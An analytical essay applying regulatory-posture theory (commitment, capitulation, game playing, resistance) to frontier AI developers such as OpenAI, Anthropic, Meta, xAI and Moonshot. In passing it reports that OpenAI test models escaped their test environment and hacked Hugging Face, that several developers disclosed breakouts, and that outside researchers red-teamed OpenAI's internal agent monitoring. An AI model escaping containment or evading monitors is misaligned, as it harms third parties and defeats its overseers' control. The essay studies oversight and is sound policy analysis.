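Better-resourced companies also reported a stronger sense of duty, more thorough compliance management and more resistance. Parker and Nielsen found the greater resistance surprising. They suggested that such companies are more likely to employ their own lawyers, who may encourage or discourage resistance. A large compliance department does not mean that a company has stopped fighting its regulator, and frontier developers have enough money to do both.

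Companies that had dealt with the ACCC took more steps to comply, but they also scored higher on game playing and resistance. An investigation may make managers both more careful and more resentful, or the ACCC may tend to investigate companies that were already combative. However, 70% of the companies had never dealt with the ACCC and must have judged it by reputation. The largest AI developers will know their regulators much better.

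About 19% of the companies thought the ACCC both strong and fair, and they were less inclined to game playing or resistance than the 46% that found it threatening and inflexible. But these opinions explained only about 1% of the variation in game playing and 2% in resistance.

### What chief executives said in public

The survey also gives some idea of how far public statements can mislead. In 2002 and 2003 the heads of several of Australia's biggest companies attacked the ACCC and its chairman, Allan Fels, in the newspapers. According to Parker and Nielsen, they called the ACCC "unfair, unjust and immoral", and one said that Fels's use of the media "smacks of the Gestapo". A reader could easily have concluded that big business in general was hostile to the regulator.

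The confidential answers were much milder. Opinions of the ACCC were fairly positive on four of the five measures Parker and Nielsen used. The exception was flexibility, because companies doubted the ACCC would change its mind once it had formed a bad opinion of somebody.

Some of the difference may reflect a real change of mood. Fels retired in 2003, before the survey began, and several respondents wrote that the ACCC had become more reasonable under his successor. The chief executives who made the news were also a small and outspoken group. Parker and Nielsen also raise the possibility, which Fels believed, that powerful companies complain about unfair procedure to weaken a regulator that is forcing them to change. A chief executive's angry interview could therefore reflect the company's resistance, his own temper or a lobbying plan, and readers can't tell which from the interview alone.

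The survey has a large gap because Parker and Nielsen had no reliable measure of whether the companies obeyed the law. The ACCC acts mainly on complaints and pursues only a small fraction of possible breaches, so its records would miss most of them. The researchers did not trust companies' own reports either, because the law consists of broad prohibitions and it is often unclear how they apply to a particular case. They could show that some companies had a more game-playing attitude than others, but not that those companies broke the law more often. The nursing-home researchers, by contrast, had good measures of conduct because inspectors visited every home and checked it against known standards.

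### Evidence from pulp mills

Environmental research bears more directly on how companies behave. In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2005) studied why some of 14 pulp and paper mills in several countries polluted less than others. The better performers differed mainly in their managers' style and in the pressure they faced over their "social licence", the tolerance of neighbours, campaigners and others whose opposition could make it hard to operate.

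The importance of managers' style gives some support to applying postures to companies, since it suggests that mills making the same product can differ in a lasting way because of how their managers think. But the social licence is a reason for regulators to be cautious. In a working paper from the same project, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton note that neighbours and campaigners sometimes demand more than the law does. A mill may then go beyond its legal duties even where this is unlikely to be profitable, though a company can do only so much unprofitable work.

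An environmental official who looked only at such a mill's emissions might conclude that its managers were committed to her mission, when they were mostly worried about the town next door. Similarly, an AI developer might run extra safety tests mainly because its business customers insist on them.

With only 14 mills, the study can suggest explanations but cannot show how common they are. Research on larger numbers of American plants addresses a narrower question, whether plants with the same owner have similar compliance records. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) cite earlier work that found that a plant is more likely to break pollution rules if another plant owned by the same company breaks them. Neither the firm's size nor its profits had a significant effect.

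This is roughly the pattern one would expect if companies had postures, with head office setting a tone that the plants follow. But plants with one owner may also share equipment, training and budgets, and any of these could produce similar records without a shared attitude. Gray and Shadbegian also cite a study that found that changes of ownership had little effect on compliance. If a company's attitude came from its owners, a new owner should eventually have made a difference. Perhaps that takes longer than the study could observe, or perhaps much of the apparent company pattern comes from the individual plants and the people who run them.

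### The people inside a developer

A frontier developer has founders, safety researchers, product managers, lawyers, lobbyists and investors, and they want different things. Parker and Nielsen's *Compliance* usefully divides the motives for obeying a rule into economic ones, such as profit, social ones, such as the respect of customers and peers, and normative ones, meaning a belief that obeying is right. A person may believe this because she agrees with the particular rule, or because she thinks people should obey the law whether or not they agree with it. Most people and companies have a mixture of these motives, and outsiders such as customers, investors and competitors can strengthen one or another.

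Parker and Nielsen apply this model to individuals and companies alike. In a company, though, different people may hold the different motives. At Tarn, the head of safety may have joined because she fears that somebody will use AI to make a biological weapon, and she would run the regulator's tests even if no law required them. The sales director accepts the tests as long as they finish before the launch. The general counsel reads each rule as narrowly as he can because he considers that his job. One of the investors has never heard of the regulator, while a lobbyist in Washington is trying to get the law repealed.

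The postures of these five people are roughly commitment, capitulation, game playing, resistance and disengagement. An official who calls the head of safety will think Tarn is an excellent company, while one who receives the general counsel's letters will think it is slippery, and both will have read the person they deal with correctly. No published study appears to have compared the attitudes of different groups inside a frontier developer, so it is hard to say how deep such divisions usually are.

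Averaging the five would not help much, because their opinions do not count equally. If Tarn's chief executive always takes the general counsel's advice on releases, the head of safety's commitment does not affect them, although it may greatly affect how honestly her team reports its test results. A new chief executive, a lawsuit or a new round of investment could also quickly give the decision to somebody else, even if none of the five changed their minds.

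The company may also respond differently to different rules and regulators. Tarn might report security breaches promptly, because it wants the government's help against hackers, but contest every request for information about its training data. It might get on well with officials in Brussels and sue the ones in California. Tan and Braithwaite's business owners varied in a similar way with their circumstances, even though they dealt with far fewer rules and regulators.

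Parker and Nielsen point out that the money, expertise and good management that help a company comply also help it exploit loopholes or fight enforcement. Tarn's best engineers could design a thorough test for dangerous capabilities or one that the model is certain to pass. A regulator that knew only how capable the engineers were could not tell which test they had designed.

Parker and Nielsen suggest asking whether compliance is part of a company's business model or an afterthought. This may be easier to answer than a question about attitudes. If Tarn's customers are banks that will not buy a model without a good safety report, Tarn has a reason to produce one, whatever anyone thinks of the regulator. If Tarn makes its money by releasing models a month before its competitors, every week of testing costs it money, and even committed staff will be under pressure to cut testing short.

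### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make a separate argument for regulating the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper written before Ball joined the US Office of Science and Technology Policy. They propose that a law on frontier AI should apply to a developer because of the developer's own characteristics, such as how much it spends each year on AI research or computing power. Most proposals would instead apply the law when a particular model crosses a threshold. American law already regulates companies based on their characteristics in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

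Ball and Ramakrishnan's main complaint is that the usual threshold, the amount of computation used in training, is a poor guide to danger. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers may find another way to make models more capable around the time such a bill takes effect. Around the time of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it had more computing power to work through a question after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

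Training computation is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or the work repeated when a training run fails and restarts. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but different states might settle them differently. A badly chosen threshold would also encourage the posture of game playing, because a developer would have a reason to keep its models just under the limit. Regulators would then have to audit training practices to catch it, at considerable cost to both sides.

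Some risks are not tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a developer's internal safety systems or a rival stealing its research secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to look at the developer's activities as a whole, including its exposure to risks like these, and to use what they learn to improve everyone's understanding of the risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would probably remove some opportunities for game playing but create others. A developer could move part of its spending to a subsidiary or partner to stay under a financial threshold, and a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model might never reach it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and their uses would still have some role. Current laws already mix the two approaches. SB 53 combines a computing threshold with a revenue threshold, and the EU's AI Act bases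 its obligations on the model but fines the company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan show why a regulator might want to supervise the whole of Tarn, but their proposal doesn't establish that Tarn has a single attitude toward its regulator. A company can owe duties, sign undertakings and pay fines even if its managers agree about nothing, and courts can hold it responsible without deciding whether it has a single attitude.

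### What a company's posture can mean

Researchers could define a company's posture as the opinion that most of its managers hold, which is what Parker and Nielsen asked about. They can at least try to measure that opinion, but it may have little to do with what the company does if a handful of people make the decisions. Researchers could instead use the chief executive's attitude. This works reasonably well for a nursing home, where the director knows the staff and walks the corridors every day, but less well for a developer with offices in several countries, whose chief executive may never read a letter from the AI Office.

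It seems better to define a company's posture by what it does toward a particular regulator, over a particular rule, during a stated period. This would include its official letters and filings, decisions its leaders approved, and things employees did without permission if the leaders found out and let them continue. An engineer's complaint on social media would not count, although it might help an official decide where to look. This definition is fairly close to Valerie Braithwaite's view of a posture as a way of presenting oneself to an authority, which companies do regularly.

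Under this definition, Tarn could resist one rule while complying willingly with another. If its general counsel and its head of safety sent the regulator contradictory answers about the same test, an official could record that Tarn had no settled posture on testing and ask the chief executive to say who had the authority to decide.

The definition creates a problem of circularity. If officials call Tarn a game player because it relabelled a new model as an update, they cannot then explain the relabelling by saying that Tarn is a game player. The term becomes useful if it helps them predict other behaviour, for example that Tarn will also interpret its duty to report incidents as narrowly as it can. Plants with the same owner have similar records, which gives some reason to expect such consistency. The tax survey gives a reason not to expect much of it, and nobody has tested for it among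 AI developers.

An official would therefore do better to write "Tarn played games with the testing rule between March and September" than "Tarn is a game player." Her colleagues can check the narrower statement against the file, and they can stop relying on it if Tarn replaces its general counsel in October and sends in the missing tests.

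## Developers that accept oversight

Commitment and capitulation both lead a company to comply, so officials cannot tell them apart by checking whether its paperwork is complete. The fictional developers Alder and Brack began to differ only when their engineers found a weakness that no rule clearly covered.

An official can therefore look for differences between capitulating and committed developers when rules are missing, weakly enforced or expensive to follow. If no rule covers the case, or the penalty is trivial, a capitulating developer faces no real demand and will probably do nothing. A committed developer should act anyway, because it shares the purpose of the rules. If compliance becomes expensive, a capitulating developer will probably start asking for exemptions, since it values good relations with officials only up to a point.

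AI developers have plenty of room to show whether they are committed to oversight or merely comply with it. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This comes close to ordering developers to be committed, but a developer could meet the requirement with an annual training course and an attendance list.

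Profit is another possible explanation for good conduct. Some pulp mills went beyond the law because they worried about their neighbours, and a developer may go beyond it because its customers are nervous. A company can still be committed to a regulator's aims partly because safety attracts customers, but knowing about the profit motive helps predict when the good conduct will stop. Companies also choose which of their voluntary acts to announce, and outsiders seldom hear about steps a company could have taken but didn't, so the public record is incomplete and favours the companies.

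### Signing the Code of Practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and the best-known Chinese developers are not on the European Commission's list. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories, and the Commission's page does not explain the difference. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so many of the smaller signatories probably made commitments that do not yet apply to them.

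Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, so a signature is some evidence of commitment. But the European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers companies that prove their compliance in another way. A company interested only in profit might sign because it is cheaper, and a capitulating company would sign because officials recommend it.

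Some signatories were openly reluctant. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said that the Code and the AI Act risked slowing down AI in Europe. Google may be both committed and resistant, as many Australian taxpayers were. Or it may have signed a code it disliked because refusing would have been more trouble.

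According to the business news site PYMNTS, OpenAI lobbied to water down the Code before committing to it. OpenAI then tried to make its signature count toward compliance in California. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He argued that national bodies can carry out reviews that a state cannot, especially those involving sensitive information.

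A committed company could make that argument. But Lehane wanted the signature itself to count as compliance, and even in Europe adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. California would have had to rely on a promise that OpenAI had made to the EU. The letter fits capitulation better, or simply a wish to go through the compliance process only once.

OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. The post describes how OpenAI's practices match the Code. OpenAI writes that for years it has tested models extensively before release, brought in outside experts and published system cards, which describe a model's tests and limits. It did much of this before any law required it, which is the best evidence of commitment in the post. But the post mentions few changes that OpenAI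 made because of the Code, and it doesn't mention the copyright chapter. That chapter could be expensive for a company that trains its models on other people's writing, but OpenAI may have left it out because the post was mostly about safety.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Code and SB 53. A separate Preparedness Framework includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". One would expect a committed company to do more than the law requires. But a cautious lawyer might also advise keeping optional promises out of the document written for regulators, because California can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework.

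OpenAI did not file a formal report about a recent security incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, and the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. A committed company might have filed the report anyway and let officials decide whether they needed it, but OpenAI may have thought that talking to them was enough. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission has since asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards. Their answers should give officials better evidence than the signatures did.

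### Support for California's law

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other developers already did, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety and disclosure to compete. It also wanted later rules to require more detail about companies' tests and to let regulators update the requirements. In December, before the law took effect, it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

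Asking for more than a bill requires is consistent with commitment to oversight, but Anthropic also had little to change, since by its own account it was already doing most of what the bill required. Legislators had also softened the text, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) connects this with lobbying by the technology industry. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing their assessments.

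Anthropic described the confidential arrangement in its endorsement, so it seems to have endorsed the softer version. It is unclear whether the company would have supported the earlier version. It had objected to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI and Meta did before SB 53 passed. GovTech counts them among the bill's most vocal opponents, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that neither opposed it publicly. They may have left public opposition to others, since Tech Policy Press reports that trade groups whose members include some of the large developers urged Newsom to veto the bill. After he signed it, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased", according to Fortune (2025). A capitulating company would say much the same about a law it could no longer avoid.

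In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to toughen its AI law, SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect the models better throughout development. In July two models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident even though SB 53 did not require it to.

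OpenAI's disclosure is better evidence of commitment than a signature, because the law did not require it. But Hugging Face could have gone public itself, and OpenAI would then have been worse off for keeping quiet. Hugging Face's chief executive had also called for compulsory disclosure 18 days before OpenAI asked for stronger rules. A capitulating company that expected new rules might have proposed some first, on terms it could accept.

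When OpenAI made the request, it did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if California did nothing. It wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* in October that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had therefore adopted at least part of its proposed rule itself, which a company that only wanted to look cooperative might not have done.

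OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including a requirement that developers assess models before releasing them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Four days later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a watchdog's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised.

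### Rules that burden rivals

Large companies may support regulation that costs them money because they can gain if it costs their competitors more. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs".

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that specialises in AI control systems. Kimura thinks the extra staff, technology and paperwork involved in OpenAI's proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers.

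A fixed monitoring cost takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. A hypothetical cost of $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earned $50 billion and 10% at one that earned $500 million. In 2025, when OpenAI wanted fewer state rules, it similarly warned that young companies often cannot absorb costs that large ones can.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that its heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic cited the exemption for smaller companies as one reason it endorsed the bill. The exemption protects most start-ups, but a company that has just crossed the threshold still pays the 10%, and legislators could lower the threshold later.

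A rule can also favour large companies and still be needed. Fire regulations may be easier for a hotel chain to follow than for a family guesthouse, but they still prevent fires. Kimura himself accepts that OpenAI might gain an advantage and that increasingly capable models might require the protections anyway.

The moat argument is therefore a weak objection to the rule but a better reason to doubt OpenAI's support as evidence of its posture. OpenAI had already tightened security after the breakout, at "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a new law would have added less to its costs than to those of a competitor that had not yet started. A developer's support would be more convincing if the rule hurt it more than its rivals. In August 2026 one such rule would have been stricter supervision of companies whose models had recently escaped, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all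 disclosed breakouts and most of their competitors had not.

### Access for outside evaluators

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This access included the models' raw reasoning.

Anthropic and OpenAI went further later in the year. METR's researchers were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, together doing the work of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI in research. METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. OpenAI let two researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood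 Research, spend three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). The outside researchers found and published gaps in both companies' safety work.

Signatories to the EU's Code are already expected to have independent evaluators test many of their models. Anthropic went beyond the Code's requirements by letting outsiders interview its staff for eleven weeks about how fast research is going. It chose METR as the evaluator even though METR (2026) had published a critical review of one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, which suggests that Anthropic wanted more than praise.

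In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that this evidence had been removed. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. A company would want to keep such information secret whether it feared a race or wanted to win one.

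Anthropic's acceptance of outside evaluation could also be read as capitulation. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that the company had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. However, METR's staff had started in August, a month before Anthropic publicly promised this kind of access. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons, since it received weeks of expert scrutiny in return for some computing, and a published assessment may reassure customers.

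In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic's arrangement with METR resembles an attempt to evade oversight, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. METR's published criticism is a good reason to doubt that it is deferential. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company that can end an inspection at will has not given up much power. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so even a fully independent evaluator may have few definite claims to verify.

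METR is also not a regulator. Meta gave it access in early 2026 without having signed the EU's Code, so a developer can evidently be open with evaluators it has chosen and still limit its cooperation with officials. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. A voluntary version of this proposal would be a much better test of whether Anthropic and OpenAI defer to a public authority, because they could not choose the inspectors or decide what the inspectors reported.

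### The weaknesses in cryptography

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that unreleased models had helped each company find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

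This looks like commitment. SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, and a mathematical discovery during testing is not obviously one, so the companies seem to have acted without being legally required to. They also gave up the scientific credit they could have earned by publishing the details.

However, both companies have strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. The government has already used export controls to order the suspension of all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After seeing this, either company would be unwise to let officials learn about such a discovery from somebody else. Both also depend on secure communications, and both brought forward their own move to newer cryptographic standards. The announcement also advertised how capable their next models will be.

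Almost any developer in this position would probably have told the government, because publishing or hiding the methods could have been disastrous for the developer itself. The notice is therefore weak evidence of posture. It also concerns only one government, since the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). A developer's handling of a smaller discovery that embarrassed only itself would be more revealing, because it could realistically stay silent.

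### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing the task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

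No regulator appears to have ordered Microsoft to write this draft, and following it could be expensive because customers may prefer a competing model that finishes the job. Both points support the commitment reading. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft has cost it very little so far. Microsoft may be trying to satisfy lawmakers before they write something stricter, as a capitulating company might. It also sells software to large organisations such as banks, which probably want AI agents they can stop.

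The draft code also deals mainly with how models should behave toward people, and much less with how Microsoft should behave toward officials. A model could shut down whenever its user asked while Microsoft's lawyers fought a regulator who wanted the model withdrawn. The code would be better evidence that Microsoft accepts oversight if the company delayed a profitable model in 2027 for failing its requirements.

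### Chinese developers

China's basic rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public there. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", prevent illegal content, and explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm. In practice, a company needs official approval before launching a public chatbot.

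In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document on how to test a model. It lists 31 risks, mostly about what a chatbot might write, such as banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

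Almost every company that wants to sell a chatbot in China will go through this process, whatever its managers privately think of the rules or the regulator. Passing it is therefore no evidence of commitment and very little evidence of capitulation, which in Valerie Braithwaite's account includes valuing the relationship with officials.

European law is compulsory too, but Google could criticise the Code in public while signing it. A Chinese company would take a much greater risk if it criticised its regulator publicly, so Chinese developers' silence does not show that they agree. They have some influence. The regulator published a draft of the measures in April 2023, invited comments for a month and issued a noticeably softer text in July, but outsiders saw little of who had argued for which changes.

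Officials and researchers could learn more about Chinese developers' motives from steps that Chinese law does not clearly require. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of a possible 57.5-point improvement.

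The 2023 measures do not specifically require developers to make a model worse at hacking, so the company may have done this out of commitment. It also made technical sense because the company planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer block dangerous requests on its own servers, so what the model learned in training matters more. Someone with enough skill could still train the missing material back in.

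But Chinese officials may have asked for the change privately, in which case Moonshot capitulated. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers who worry about Chinese models. The change does not seem to have hurt Moonshot much. On 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Moonshot's choice would be stronger evidence of commitment if it removed such material again even though doing so put its next model behind Alibaba's.

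## Developers that oppose, ignore or work around oversight

Resisters are the easiest to study because they usually explain their objections publicly. Disengaged companies leave little evidence, and skilled game players look much like companies that comply. Most of the public evidence about AI developers is therefore about resistance, but disengagement and game playing may be just as common.

### Meta's refusal to sign the Code

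On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign the EU's Code of Practice, and it still has not signed. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, Kaplan thought the Code created legal uncertainty, demanded more than the AI Act and could slow down AI in Europe.

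Meta's refusal to sign the voluntary code fits the posture of resistance, because Kaplan gave reasons and argued about the content of the rules. His statement shows what Meta thought of the code, but it is much weaker evidence of how Meta will treat the Act, which binds the company whether or not it signs.

He complained about uncertainty even though the Commission offers signatories more legal certainty than it offers other companies. He may have meant that a signatory takes on duties that are not in the Act and cannot be sure what will happen if it misses one. A cautious lawyer could advise against signing for that reason without being hostile to regulators. Meta may also have had a commercial reason. It published the weights of its Llama models at the time, and a developer cannot monitor or recall a model that people have downloaded. Promises about what happens after release could therefore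 have burdened Meta more than OpenAI.

Mistral was one of several European companies that asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years. After the Commission declined, Mistral signed the whole Code. Meta refused to sign the Code, but a few months later it let METR's evaluators examine its most capable internal models. Officials could not have predicted either decision from the companies' complaints alone. They can now learn more by demanding documents from Meta. A full and prompt answer would suggest that Meta objects only to the Code.

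### xAI in court

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Code's safety chapter and left out the chapters on transparency and copyright. It has also sued two American states, and one of the lawsuits concerns much the same subject as the missing chapters.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as who owns the datasets, whether they include copyrighted material and when the developer collected them. xAI sued in December 2025, shortly before the first deadline. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes both sides' arguments. xAI contends that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, that the wording is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would unconstitutionally take its property. It argues that even a partial account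 of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries give facts about a product that help people compare AI systems, and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's challenge to it continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". The company appealed. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

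Although xAI sued, it has published a summary that names broad groups of data, such as public internet material. OpenAI published a similarly general summary without suing. xAI's decision to sue and also publish is close to Valerie Braithwaite's picture of a resister, who still treats the authority as worth arguing with.

The second lawsuit, which xAI filed against Colorado in April 2026, is harder to interpret. It challenges a law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. According to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law* (2026), xAI said the law would force it to make its Grok model reflect the state's views on diversity, and complained about a "patchwork" of state rules. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists four constitutional objections, including free speech and interference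 with trade between states. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side.

Later that month xAI and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to pause the case while legislators considered replacing the law, according to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado* (2026). The attorney general agreed not to investigate xAI or enforce the law against it in the meantime, so xAI obtained a delay without having to persuade a judge that it was right.

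If xAI sued every state shortly before its law took effect, it could postpone its duties for years whether or not its arguments were any good, which a game player might want. But the timing alone is weak evidence of game playing, because a company that sincerely believes a law is unconstitutional also has to sue before the law takes effect to avoid obeying it. Legislators were also reconsidering Colorado's law, which suggests that others saw problems with it too.

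Both lawsuits are consistent with xAI's partial signature of the Code. The company seems to accept some official supervision of dangerous capabilities but objects when governments ask what data its models were trained on or influence what the models say. This distinction is more useful than saying that xAI resists regulation, because an official in Brussels could use it to predict which requests the company will fight.

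### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their executives can also resist a rule by trying to replace the people who write it. In the United States they can do so through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, wants a single federal law to override state AI rules. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists contributions of $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman together. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), such committees aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

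Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that supports AI regulation, spent a combined $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He lost the Democratic primary in June.

Developers have funded both sides of the political dispute over AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, part of the Public First network. Gage's figures through 6 November show that Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million, while committees that want stricter rules or oppose the industry more generally spent $44.4 million.

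Leading the Future did badly in November. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of the money from cryptocurrency and AI committees in competitive races went to losing candidates (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The committees can still spend in later elections, and Congress may yet override the state laws.

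OpenAI's posture is difficult to infer from this evidence. The Brockmans' donation was personal, and in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the kind of state law that Leading the Future wants Congress to override. The two positions could reflect a disagreement inside the company, or they could be compatible, since OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules and might support state laws only until Congress passes them. An official could reasonably record the donation as evidence about one powerful executive and the letters to California and Congress as evidence about the company.

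The donors' posture also depends on what they want in place of the state laws. Donors who want a strong federal regulator are resisting fifty regulators but would accept one. Donors who expect Congress to cancel the state laws and replace them with little are trying to escape regulation, which is closer to the dismissive postures. Donors can sincerely promise to support a federal law and still be content if Congress never passes one.

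Anthropic's donation needs the same scrutiny, because spending money to elect sympathetic lawmakers is the same activity whether they favour more regulation or less. The company may have donated because it believes in regulation, or because it expects to cope with strict rules better than its competitors. It may also want good relations with the legislators who will write those rules.

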